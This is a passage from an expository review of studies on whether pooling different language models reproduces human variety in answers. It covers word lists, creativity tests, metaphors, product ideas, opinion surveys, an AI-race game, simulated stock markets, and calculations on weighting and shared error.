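| Model | Vocabulary |
|---|---|
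| A | fun, fire, fan, fish, fox, frog, flag, fork |
| B | fun, fire, fish, feather |

A and B share three words, so their overlap is 3/4, or 0.75. B adds only "feather" to A's words. The pool has nine distinct words, compared with the twelve it would have had without any overlap.

The actual average overlap across the 21 configurations was 0.74. It was 0.90 among Anthropic's models, with some pairs as high as 0.99, and 0.72 among OpenAI's, where the old GPT-3.5 Turbo had the least in common with the rest. At an overlap of 0.74, adding the median configuration's 110 words to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 226 would contribute about 29 new ones, and pooling cannot add words that none of the models gives.

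High overlap does not explain the result by itself, though. People used 197 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 226 words, an overlap of 0.87, which is higher than between most pairs of models. Yet adding the people's words to Claude's would more than double the total. The coefficient shows only that the smaller vocabulary lies mostly inside the larger one. A pool stays narrow when the vocabularies overlap and are all small, as they were here. Qiu and colleagues overstate the overlap when they write that roughly three-quarters of any model's vocabulary appeared in every other model. Even if Claude 3.7 Sonnet had used all 62 of Grok's words, they would make up only 27 per cent of Claude's vocabulary.

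A model asked for 17 words starting with F gives much the same 17 each time, although the models can produce many more. GPT-4 Turbo's overlong lists averaged about 74. The prompt didn't ask for unusual words. One that did might have produced many more, but that would be a different test, since the people weren't asked for unusual words either. The experiment also covers only one letter in one language, and results could differ for others.

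### Seven unrelated models take creativity tests

Models should differ more on a task that explicitly asks for originality. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave three standard creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people recruited on Prolific. They later published the work in a journal as *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (2026).

In the Alternative Uses Task, respondents list creative uses for an everyday object, in this case a book, fork, table, hammer or pair of pants. In Forward Flow, they start from a word such as "candle" and write the next word that comes to mind, then the next, up to 20 times. In the Divergent Association Task, they list ten words that are as unrelated to each other as possible.

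For the main comparison, Wenger and Kenett used only seven models, each from a different developer: AI21 Jamba 1.5 Large, Gemini 1.5, Command R Plus, Llama 3 70B, Mistral Large, GPT-4o and Phi 3 Medium. They used a separate program to turn each respondent's answers to a prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They then measured the distance between every pair of respondents. A distance of 0 means that the embeddings point in the same direction, and 1 means that the answers are unrelated. Each pair of models consists of two different models, so the distances measure how much models differ from each other, not how much one model varies between runs.

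| Test | Average distance between models | Average distance between people | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative Uses | 0.459 | 0.738 | 2.2 |
| Forward Flow | 0.534 | 0.835 | 2.0 |
| Divergent Association | 0.665 | 0.819 | 1.4 |

The effect size is the difference between the two averages divided by their pooled standard deviation, and psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 large. The paper's tiny p-values make the result look more certain than it is, because seven models make only 21 pairs and each model appears in six of them. Still, chance is unlikely to explain gaps this wide on all three tests.

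Scoring the models one at a time would not have revealed how much their answers overlapped. Individually, the models were slightly more original than people on two of the tests (0.711 against 0.696 on Alternative Uses, for example) and slightly less original on Forward Flow. A single model can also repeat itself across answers. In *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4 Turbo included "ocean" in more than 90 per cent of its lists of unrelated words for the Divergent Association Task, although the word may be a perfectly good choice in any one list.

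Wenger and Kenett also checked whether models from the same family are more alike, by comparing five Llama models with the unrelated ones on ten objects. The average distance was almost the same, 0.441 among the Llamas and 0.445 among the unrelated models, although the full distribution leaned slightly towards more similarity among the Llamas. Choosing unrelated models therefore added almost no variety on this creative task, even though a wider choice of developers had seemed an obvious way to improve He-Yueya and colleagues' mathematics pool.

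Part of the gap between models and people comes from how the answers are written. When Wenger and Kenett kept only one-word uses, the distances rose to 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people, and the effect size halved from 2.2 to 1.1. The remaining gap is large, as they stress, but this is a big change for a check on format.

The study also tested a prompt that asked for novel, original and bold answers and promised 200 dollars for the highest score. The distance between models rose from 0.459 to 0.576, closing about two-fifths of the gap. Oddly, telling the models to be bland and unoriginal also raised the distance, to 0.492. All seven models in the study were out by 2024, and most are now old.

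In an account from Duke University, Wenger says commercial models give similar answers because they all learn from the same data, essentially the whole internet, and have the same goal. This hunch led to the study. The test results are consistent with it but can't separate the effect of shared data from that of similar training afterwards.

### Metaphors from 644 writers and their simulated doubles

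Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, gave the models more help. They recruited 644 people, about half of them native English speakers and the rest speaking 34 other native languages between them. Each person wrote four metaphors, for a boring class, a disgusting food or drink, a terrible film and a messy room. The instructions asked for novel, surprising comparisons without clichés. Some people worked alone, some received ideas from GPT-4o, and some used it only to explain a metaphor they had thought of themselves.

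Dong and Yakura built a persona for every writer from the person's real background, including age, education, income, politics and native language. Three models answered for all the personas, with much the same request for novelty. The researchers then measured how similar each metaphor's embedding was to the average embedding of the group's other metaphors on the same topic. Lower similarity means a more varied group.

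| Group | Average similarity to the rest |
|---|---|
| Non-native speakers without AI | 0.398 |
| Native speakers without AI | 0.421 |
| People given ideas by AI | 0.457 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, some personas writing in their native language | 0.528 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, all in English | about 0.56 |
| Qwen3.5-27b, all in English | about 0.57 |
| GPT-4o mini, some personas writing in their native language | 0.606 |
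| GPT-4o mini, all in English | 0.698 |

Every simulated group was less varied than every human group, including the people who had received ideas from a model. When all answers were in English, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most varied of the three models, had 75.3 per cent of the diversity of people working alone. Having the personas of some non-native speakers write in their own language and translate afterwards increased diversity for all three models, most of all for GPT-4o mini, but not enough to match any human group.

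Raising the sampling temperature reduced the similarity between answers until it levelled off at about 0.50, which was still 0.04 higher than in the least varied human group. Only GPT-4o mini at a temperature of 2 fell below that level, and about one in seven of its words was gibberish.

The prompts in this experiment did ask for unusual answers, so the wording of the request probably doesn't fully explain the lack of variety in the F-word lists. But Dong and Yakura never combined the three models. They argue that spreading writers across providers would not restore diversity, partly because all three models fell short. This doesn't follow, because three models that each repeated a different metaphor would together supply three metaphors. Their experiment shows that one model with many personas is too uniform, but leaves open how far a mixture would have closed the gap.

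### A pool that nearly matched people

One mixture came very close to human diversity. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) asked models for new products for college students that would sell for less than $50, and compared the models' ideas with those of students in a product design course. They measured diversity as one minus the average similarity between the embeddings of pairs of ideas.

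| Source of 100 ideas | Diversity |
|---|---|
| People | 0.773 |
| Pool of four models | 0.763 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.756 |
| Gemini Pro 2.0 | 0.752 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.752 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.682 |

The pool contained 25 ideas from each of the four models. Its diversity was not significantly different from people's, whereas each model alone fell short. This is the best result for pooling on any creative task so far. Unlike the F-word pool, this one was more diverse than its best member, GPT-4 Turbo, but only by 0.007, and the confidence intervals overlap. Most of the pool's diversity came from choosing three models that were already nearly as varied as people.

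The models also had an advantage over the students. Each model wrote lists of 100 ideas with its earlier ideas in context, so it could avoid repeating them, while each student contributed one or a few ideas without seeing everyone else's. When Terwiesch and colleagues had GPT-4o produce one idea per session instead, the diversity of its ideas dropped sharply. A model pool in which each run stands for one person works like those separate sessions, so it would probably do worse than 0.763.

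Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, show why the difference between one long list and many short ones matters. They had 99 people and 99 separate sessions of GPT-4o each suggest ten fitness products, one after another. They sorted every idea by type of exercise or health goal, psychological need and form of product, using 28 categories in all. Within a session, GPT-4o's ideas were as varied as one person's, with each further idea adding about 1.02 new categories for both.

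The sessions' first ideas, however, were much alike. The first ideas of ten people covered 14.3 categories on average, while those of ten GPT-4o sessions covered 8.7. Across all ideas, people used 208 different combinations of the three kinds of category and GPT-4o used 89. A single session therefore resembles a reasonably inventive person, but the 99 sessions together show much less variety than a group of people. Deng and colleagues closed this gap by giving each session a different persona, which is one of several ways to make a single model vary.

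Four models could also match the diversity of the students' ideas and still miss many of the products that students suggest. Terwiesch and colleagues found that even after increasing the number of AI ideas from 100 to 1,000, some regions of the idea space that people had explored remained hard for the models to reach.

*Semantic Variability of Replies Across LLMs* (2026) compared the replies that different models gave to the same chat message, using 100 replies per model. When the prompt left out the earlier conversation, the average similarity was 0.75 to 0.78 between replies from the same model and 0.44 to 0.60 between replies from different models. Mixing these models would therefore add variety, but their replies were consistently unlike those that people had written.

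### How much of the gap is wording?

Apart from the F-word lists, where two words are either the same or not, most of these results depend on embeddings, which respond to wording as well as meaning. In one example from Deng and colleagues, two people both suggested eating more fruit but worded it differently, and their answers had a similarity of only 0.37. In another, a model's ideas for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope scored 0.71, largely because both descriptions mention sensors, tracking and an app. Deng and colleagues estimate that the gap between people and GPT-4o looks two to three times as large when measured with embeddings as with categories.

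Terwiesch and colleagues tested the same worry by rephrasing all the ideas, and 80 to 90 per cent of the gap remained. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the two measures treat shared features differently. The kettlebell and the jump rope would both still have sensors and an app after rephrasing, and whether they are two ideas or one idea applied twice is a matter of judgement. The categories have a weakness too, because language models sorted the ideas into them. But people came out ahead on both measures, so wording affects the size of the gap more than whether there is one.

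How similar models appear also depends on what their answers are compared with. The best-known study of similarity between models is *Artificial Hivemind* (2025). As the public broadcaster KQED describes it, the researchers put 100 open-ended questions to 70 models, 50 times each, and often could not tell the answers of different companies' models apart. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues re-examined the evidence in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) and found it weaker than it first appeared. The original study's main example was that answers to "Write a metaphor involving time" fall into two clusters, but several kinds of analysis contradict this. The original study also compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, but any two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than a metaphor resembles an essay on global warming, whoever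 writes them.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that some similarity remains after allowing for this, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real. Their objection to the baseline does not apply to the experiments with F words, creativity tests or metaphors, because these compare models with people doing the same task. Those smaller studies are therefore better evidence about pooling than the study with 70 models.

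### Newer models are not reliably more varied

In the F-word lists, newer models were often less varied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave 226 distinct words, Claude 4 Sonnet 74 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 110. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 83 and Gemini 3 Pro 73. OpenAI's counts fell from 148 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 73 for GPT-4.1, then rose to between 139 and 158 for GPT-5.2.

Longer reasoning had no consistent effect either. Turning on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking mode cut its distinct words from 226 to 137, and the two later Sonnets also produced fewer with thinking on. GPT-5.2's count rose with reasoning effort, from 139 at the low setting to 158 at the high one.

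A model that gives varied answers on one task may not do so on another. OpenAI's o3-mini produced the second most varied words beginning with F, but it came last in Terwiesch and colleagues' product test because so many of its ideas were desk organisers. A researcher assembling a pool would have to test the candidate models on the task they will be used for.

Terwiesch and colleagues found that most later models produced more varied product ideas than the original GPT-4. Deng and colleagues found the opposite when they compared separate sessions. The first ideas from ten GPT-5.6 Sol sessions covered 4.2 categories, compared with 8.7 for the older GPT-4o. Ten identical ideas would cover three categories, so the sessions began with almost the same product each time. The long lists may not show this repetition, because a newer model can be better at avoiding its own earlier ideas and still start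 from the same one in each new session.

*Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) compared models released from 2023 onwards on Alternative Uses and a set of open-ended questions, and found that answers had become more similar over time. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) applied 25 measures to models from 2024 to 2026 and found a more mixed result. On most measures, newer models repeated themselves more. Different models became more alike in overall meaning, as measured by embeddings, but less alike in wording and the finer details of content. If this continues, a pool of new models will depend more on differences between models, because each one will contribute less variety. Some of those differences will be in phrasing, which may raise a diversity score without adding many new ideas.

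## Surveys, games and markets: models that differ, but not as people do

Opinion surveys and games have no right answer for strong models to agree on, and models often differ a great deal on them. A pool of models can therefore show the between-model variance that was missing on the word lists. But each model tends to give much the same answer every time, so most of the pool's variety comes from differences between a few large blocks of near-identical answers.

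### Eight models and a housing project

In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared eight open models with 843 Americans from a survey experiment on affordable housing. Each person rated their support, from 1 to 4, for a project 2 miles from home and for one an eighth of a mile away. The models answered as personas with a party identity (Democrat, Republican or Independent) and a housing tenure (renting, paying a mortgage or owning outright). Each model had about 720 runs at a temperature of 0.7.

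| Respondents | Change in support when the project is near | Extra change among owners | Median variance relative to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | −0.47 | −0.29 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | −0.64 | −0.24 | 0.10 |
| Phi-4 14B | −0.27 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.87 | −0.05 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.96 | −0.03 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.21 | +0.13 | 0.28 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +0.03 | +0.04 | 0.18 |
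| OLMo 2 7B | +0.03 | +0.01 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.17 | −0.07 | 0.14 |

For the last column, the researchers split the answers into 27 cells by party, tenure and question (the third question was about affordable housing statewide) and divided the model's variance by the human variance in each cell. Qwen 2.5 14B came closest to people on the study's main test, the difference between owners and renters, but its median ratio was only 0.1. Three models have a median of zero, which means that every run gave the same answer in at least half of the cells.

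Cai and colleagues did not pool the models, but their figures imply that a pool with equal numbers of runs from each would show an average fall in support of 0.466 points, almost exactly the human 0.465. This match is luck, because the large falls in Llama and the Gemmas offset the small rises in Mistral, OLMo and the smaller Qwen. In the same pool, the difference between owners and renters would shrink from 0.285 to 0.044.

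The pool would also look fairly varied. Rough estimates from the published confidence intervals put the standard deviation of the change in support at about 0.8 among people and 0.67 in the pool. Differences between models account for slightly more than half of the pool's variance. But the published figures imply that about 96 per cent of Gemma 2's runs lowered their support by exactly one point, and that about 97 per cent of OLMo 2's runs gave both projects the same rating. Much of the variety in such a pool depends on which model is answering, whereas people of the same party and tenure react differently from one another.

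The researchers also measured the total-variation distance between Qwen 2.5 14B's answers and people's. For two sets of shares *p* and *q*, this is

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

or the fraction of answers in one set that would have to change to match the other. Across the 18 cells for the near and far projects, the distance averaged 0.56 between Qwen and people, compared with 0.10 between two human samples of matching size. More than half of Qwen's answers would have to change, even though it passed the main test.

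Errors also cancel within Qwen 2.5 14B. The model's extra fall in support among owners was far too small for Republicans (0.04, against 0.34 in people) and too large for Independents (0.50, against 0.33), so the average was close to the human figure. The model's effect also shifted by 0.37 depending on which project the prompt described first, which is more than the effect itself. In people, the shift was 0.04, no more than chance would produce.

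Unusable answers are another problem when assembling a pool. When the researchers varied the questions that came before the housing ones, only 171 of Mistral's 720 runs were complete. Just 29 of the 180 matched sets had usable answers under all four versions, and all 29 came from Democratic personas. Discarding failed runs would have removed Mistral's Republican and Independent personas from that comparison.

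### Do models disagree where people disagree?

Models sometimes do differ as people do. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared models with human coders, who sort texts into categories by following written rules. The models disagreed with one another much more on texts that had divided the human coders. Much of that disagreement probably comes from ambiguity in the texts or the rules, which are the same for the models and the coders.

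The housing questions are clear, and people disagree about them largely because their lives differ. A model's only information about a persona's life is what the prompt contains, and its answers tend to depend too heavily on those few facts. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, gave two Claude and two Llama models profiles of real respondents to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. Political views explained about 10 per cent of the variation in people's attitudes to gender roles, but 60 to 69 per cent in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5 per cent for people and up to 67 per cent for the models.

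The overall shares choosing each answer were much closer to the human ones, especially when Chen and colleagues asked the models for a probability for each option. Pooling models could improve the first measure for the wrong reason. If four models disagree about what conservatives think, the conservatives in the pool will vary more and politics will explain less of the total variation. But the extra variation would come from differences between models, and two conservative personas answered by the same model would be as alike as before.

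Models can also get the average answer wrong. *Synthetic social data* (2025) compared six models with people on the World Values Survey and found that the models' means differed from the human mean by a statistically significant amount in 94.4 per cent of 90 comparisons. One human respondent was more accurate than the synthetic data 47.5 per cent of the time, and two were more accurate 60.8 per cent of the time.

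A full set of answers usually reveals a model even more clearly. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė trained classifiers to separate real Lithuanian employees from simulated ones. Given one of each, the classifiers could tell which was which about 99 per cent of the time, and none of the 37 models passed the test. Mixing models changes how many respondents of each kind a pool contains but doesn't make any simulated respondent harder to recognise.

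### Nine models in a two-player race

One game gives a much better result for pooling, at first sight. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people compete in an imaginary race to develop AI. In every round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moves a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earns the player 1.4 points more in that round, whatever the opponent does.

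The race lasts at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth onwards has a one in five chance of being the last. The player in front at the end wins 100 points, or the two players share them if they are level. But the winner, unlike the loser, risks a setback that takes away both the prize and all earlier earnings. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent that is fixed for each race. With a maximum of 60 per cent, a winner who played Unsafe half the time has a 30 per cent chance of ending with nothing.

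People's attitudes to risk, measured separately, did not predict how often they played Unsafe. In exploratory analyses, the best predictor was the opponent's previous move, with people more likely to play Unsafe if the opponent had just done so. Players who had fallen behind also tended to play Unsafe more often.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had nine models play the same game against copies of themselves. They sorted the 341 human players into four types by features such as the first move, the overall rate of Unsafe play and the reaction to the opponent. Roughly, the types are players who start cautiously, those who start aggressively and answer the opponent in kind, those who try to catch up, and those who repeat their own previous move. The researchers then assigned each model run to the type it most resembled.

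| Players | Aggressive | Cautious | Catch-up | Persister |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 49.9% | 39.0% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5-nano | 0% | 99.2% | 0% | 0.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.8% | 77.5% | 1.7% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 33.3% | 51.7% | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 59.2% | 14.2% | 26.7% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 72.5% | 3.3% | 24.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.3% | 1.7% | 20.0% | 0% |
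| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 76.7% | 0% | 23.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83.3% | 0% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Equal mixture of the nine | 50.8% | 34.9% | 12.9% | 1.4% |

The last row is not in the paper. It is simply the average of the nine rows above it, which is what a pool with equal numbers of runs from each model would contain. Its total-variation distance from people is

$$\frac{0.9 + 4.1 + 7.3 + 4.2}{2} \approx 8 \text{ percentage points}$$

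or 0.08. The best single model, GPT-5.4-nano, has a distance of 0.19. Two random samples of 341 people would differ by about 0.04 from chance alone, so the mixture is only about twice as far from people as a second human sample would be. On this measure pooling works well.

The match depends on a lucky balance between cautious and aggressive models. Without the three Geminis, the distance rises to 0.17, and without GPT-5-nano and the two Claudes it rises to 0.31. A researcher who chose different models could easily have missed the match. Nearly all the persisters come from GPT-5.4-nano.

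The mixture also combines races at three levels of maximum risk. Claude Opus 5 plays Unsafe almost always when the maximum risk is 10 per cent and almost never when it is 90. A third of its runs are classed as aggressive, and these are probably the third with the lowest risk. The model is applying one rule to different conditions, although the table makes it look like two kinds of player. Its runs would hardly vary within a single condition, whereas people's rates of Unsafe play covered almost the whole range at each level of risk.

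The four types are only a rough division. On a common measure of how cleanly groups separate, where 1 is perfect, they score between 0.24 and 0.32. Pham and colleagues also grouped the first five rounds of play with a method that does not fix the number of types in advance. This gave 11 patterns, and people showed all of them. All of Claude Opus 5's runs and 93 per cent of Claude Sonnet 5's fell into two, while 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's fell into three.

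A simple classifier that guessed who had played those five rounds shows the same contrast. It recognised 96.7 per cent of runs by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. It recognised only 33.2 per cent of human players, the lowest figure for any group, because different people played like different models.

Matching shares also don't mean that players make their moves for the same reasons. The researchers trained a separate statistical model on each group to predict its next move from five facts about the race. The opponent's previous move carried 48 per cent of the predictive weight for people, 51 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, which was the closest to people, and 4 per cent for GPT-5-nano. The gap between the players mattered most for GPT-5-nano, and the maximum risk mattered most for two of the Geminis.

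### When different models trade with one another

The models in the race played only copies of themselves, so a mixture calculated afterwards cannot show how they would have played against each other. If different models raced each other, one that copies its opponent would behave differently against GPT-5-nano than against a Gemini model.

In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) put different models into the same simulated stock market, of a kind known for producing bubbles. Every trader starts with 100 units of cash and four shares. In each of 30 periods, cash earns 5 per cent interest and each share pays a dividend of 0.4 or 1, with equal chances. At the end, each share is worth 14. The average dividend of 0.7 is 5 per cent of 14, so a share is worth 14 throughout, and the instructions warn traders that they may lose money if they pay more than that near the end.

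People paid far more. In 19 markets with 342 people, the average price was 31.3 and the highest was 102. The researchers then ran markets with 20 copies of one model, and three mixed markets with 24 traders each, four from each of six models. The table shows the typical distance between the price and 14 (the paper's root mean squared error), and how closely the price followed the average human price over time.

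| Market | Typical distance from 14 | Correlation with the human price |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.8 | −0.40 |
| Mistral Large | 2.4 | −0.11 |
| Grok-2 | 4.2 | 0.56 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 | 0.49 |
| Six models mixed | 2.4 | 0.27 |
| People | 20.7 | |

The six models differed. Grok-2 produced a small bubble and a crash, GPT-3.5 a steady rise without a crash, and Gemini a dip below 14 that was larger than in any human market. But mixing the models did not produce a market like the human ones. Prices stayed near 14 in two of the three mixed markets, and the third had a bubble that peaked lower than human bubbles usually do. The traders also ended with similar wealth, averaging between 669 and 690 for each model.

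Mixing models may even have made bubbles less likely. The mean squared error was 5.9 in the mixed markets, compared with an average of 9.0 across the six kinds of single-model market. This is probably because a bubble needs traders willing to buy above 14, and traders who know what a share is worth will sell to them, which pushes the price back down. Other traders in a market can cancel out the effect of unusual models, whose answers would remain in a pooled survey.

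Three mixed markets are too few to show how often bubbles occur, and all six models date from 2024 or earlier. People also had only 20 seconds to enter their orders, a pressure the models did not face. Still, the gap between 2.4 and 20.7 is very large, and Henning and colleagues advise against using models even to pilot such experiments. Pham and colleagues cite *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (2025) for a milder version of the same result. In its markets, simulated traders reproduced broad differences between conditions but used less varied strategies than people.

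### Choosing weights to match people

A defender of pooling can reply that equal shares are arbitrary and that better weights might repair the mixture. If model *m* gives answer *x* with probability $p_m(x)$, a weighted pool gives it with probability

$$q(x) = \sum_m w_m\,p_m(x), \qquad w_m \ge 0, \quad \sum_m w_m = 1$$

Weighting the models can bring a pool closer to people only within the range of its members. In the race, no mixture could contain more than 11.7 per cent persisters, the highest share in any model.

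A pool of models can closely match the human shares of each type of player in the race. One with 48 per cent GPT-5.4-nano, 30 per cent Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 22 per cent Claude Opus 5 would contain 39.5 per cent cautious players, 48.3 per cent aggressive ones, 6.6 per cent catch-up players and 5.6 per cent persisters. Its distance from the human shares is less than 0.02, smaller than the usual difference between two human samples.

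But the weights in this example come from the same shares they reproduce, so the close fit does not test whether pooling works. And although the pool would have the right mixture of types, most of its members would hardly react to what their opponent does. For GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which together make up 78 per cent of the pool, the opponent's previous move carries only 7 per cent of the predictive weight, compared with 48 per cent for people.

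Two studies test fitted weights on questions left out of the fitting. In one, *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) took nine models' answers to American opinion questions. For each of 50 people per survey, they fitted a separate set of weights to four-fifths of the person's answers and used it to predict the rest. The weighted combinations had smaller errors than the best single model, and adding models generally reduced the errors.

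Some of this gain would occur even if the weights captured nothing about the person, because the study measured squared error, which averaging different predictions tends to reduce. Suppose someone answers "yes", and one model gives that answer a probability of 100 per cent while another gives it 0. Their errors are 0 and 2, an average of 1, but an equal combination predicts 50 per cent for each answer and has an error of 0.5. The method also averages the models' predictions for one person at a time, so simulating a population this way would require a set of real answers from every member.

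*Prompts to Proxies* (Wang, Khoo and Wang, 2025) used one model to play up to 300 personas and fitted a single set of weights to them to match the answers of a whole population. On a science survey with 129 questions, simple averaging of the personas had a mean squared error of 0.0332 on the questions left out of the fitting. Fitted weights cut this to 0.0087, reducing the typical error for an answer option from about 18 percentage points to about 9. The fitting required the real answer shares for 85 per cent of the questions, about 110 of them. The researchers offer the method for predicting answers to new questions within a survey, not for replacing the survey.

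Published answer shares are often easy to find, but they don't show how one person's answers relate to each other. To fit weights to those relationships, a researcher would need complete answer sheets from individual people, like those of the 50 students whose answers set the shares in the algebra pool. For a race or a market, the researcher would need full records of play, including what each player had seen before each move.

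Even with such data, each weight applies to a whole model, so a pool cannot combine one model's reactions with another's variety. Claude Sonnet 5's choices depend on the opponent's last move about as much as people's do, so a pool would need a large share of Sonnet to match people in this respect. But 77.5 per cent of Sonnet's runs are cautious, twice the human share, and none are persisters. Weighting changes only how often a model's existing behaviour appears in the pool, while training the model on people's choices could in principle change how it reacts.

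## Why adding models can leave the gap open

Adding a model to a pool can introduce behaviour that reweighting the existing models cannot. Four simple calculations show how much of the gap new models could close, each under assumptions that real models only partly meet.

### A pool contains only its members' answers

If each model has a fixed probability of giving an answer *x*, the pool's weighted average *q*(*x*) lies between the lowest and the highest of those probabilities:

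$$\min_m p_m(x) \;\le\; q(x) \;\le\; \max_m p_m(x)$$

An answer that no model gives never appears in the pool. If people give such answers 20 per cent of the time, the total-variation distance between the pool's answers and people's answers is at least 0.20, however the models are weighted.

A pool can have a larger variance than any model in it. Suppose one model always answers 1 on a four-point scale and another always answers 4. Pooling equal numbers of answers from each gives a variance of 2.25, the largest possible on that scale, but the pool contains no answers of 2 or 3.

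There is also a limit on how much variety pooling can add. The effective number of answers is a count in which rare answers matter less:

$$N_{\text{answers}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_x q(x)\,\ln q(x)\Big)$$

The effective number of answers is ten if ten answers are equally common, and close to one if a single answer dominates. Pooling *K* models in equal shares can raise this number to at most *K* times the members' geometric average, and it reaches that limit only if no two models ever give the same answer. The F-word pool stayed far below the limit because its members' vocabularies overlapped heavily.

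Real models rarely give an answer a probability of exactly zero, so in practice "never" means too rarely to turn up in the sample. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked each of 15 models for 50 metaphors about time, 80.5 per cent of the answers compared time to a river. Among the 617 answers that settled on one metaphor, the effective number of metaphors was 1.86. They also relabelled 2,150 answers from 43 of the models in *Artificial Hivemind*. These contained 144 different comparisons, but 90.2 per cent used the river and 4.5 per cent used the next most common, a thief. The rarer metaphors do appear, but they get very little weight in a pool that gives every model an equal share.

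Nobody knows whether people would use the river comparison less often than language models do. It goes back at least to Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues collected some answers from crowdworkers but left them out because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

### More varied ability, the same order of questions

For the second calculation, suppose that all the models share one set of Rasch difficulties and differ only in ability. The pool's pass rate on question *i* is

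$$P_i = \sum_m w_m\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_m-b_i)}}$$

Every term in the sum falls as the difficulty *b* rises, so a question that is harder for the models has a lower pass rate in the pool, whatever the mix of abilities. If the models' order of difficulty differs from people's, no mix of weak and strong models will make the pool match the human order.

In the invented example below, people find question 3 the hardest, while the models find question 2 the hardest.

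| | Difficulty for people | Difficulty for models | Pass rate, people of ability 0 | Pass rate, models of ability 0 | Pass rate, half the models at −2 and half at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | −1 | −1 | 73% | 73% | 61% |
| Question 2 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 27% | 39% |
| Question 3 | 1 | 0 | 27% | 50% | 50% |
| Standard deviation of total score | | | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.22 |

Varying the models' ability spreads their scores about 1.5 times as widely, but question 2 is still harder for them than question 3.

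Real models do not all have exactly the same order. In the algebra pool, GPT-3.5's order was close to the students', but Llama 2's was not. Adding a model with a different order changes the pool's order, but does not necessarily bring it closer to the human one.

### Averaging cancels only the private part of an error

The third calculation allows the models to disagree with one another. Let the difficulty of question *i* for model *m* be

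$$b_{im} = h_i + s_i + u_{im}$$

where *h* is the difficulty for people, *s* is a deviation that all the models share, and *u* is a deviation private to one model. The three parts are assumed to vary independently from question to question. If the models have similar abilities, the pool's difficulties are roughly the average of its members' difficulties. In an average of *K* models the private deviations partly cancel, and their variance falls to 1/*K* of its original size. The shared deviation is the same in every model, so it doesn't cancel at all. The correlation with people's difficulties is

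$$r_K = \frac{\sigma_h}{\sqrt{\sigma_h^2+\sigma_s^2+\sigma_u^2/K}}$$

The table shows the result when all three variances equal 1, and when there is no shared deviation.

| Number of models | Correlation with people | Correlation if nothing is shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| No limit | 0.71 | 1.00 |

This explains both the gains and the plateau. The first few models help noticeably, and ten achieve nearly all the possible improvement. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, averaging ten models raised the correlation with fourth-graders' pass rates to 0.73, from a typical 0.61 for a single model. Given those two figures, the formula puts the ceiling for averaging similar models at about 0.75.

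The ceiling applies only to adding models of the same quality. It is higher for models with a smaller shared deviation, so choosing better models can narrow the gap even when adding more of the same quality cannot.

In the example with equal variances, two models' difficulties correlate at 0.67 with each other but at only 0.58 with people's. Li and colleagues found that 21 models' difficulty ratings also agreed with one another more than with people's. Agreement among models is therefore poor evidence that they are right about people.

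*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) uses much the same structure for models' mistakes, with one factor common to all models and separate noise for each.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how much of their error language models share on one kind of task. They gave 15 open models 529 Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to know exactly, and collected 2.51 million answers. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an estimate ten times too high has an error of 1. Across questions, the errors of two answers from the same model correlated at 0.906, and those of two answers from different models at 0.591. If all the models' errors varied about equally, 59 per cent of the variance was common to the models, 32 per cent was specific to the model and 9 per cent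 to the run.

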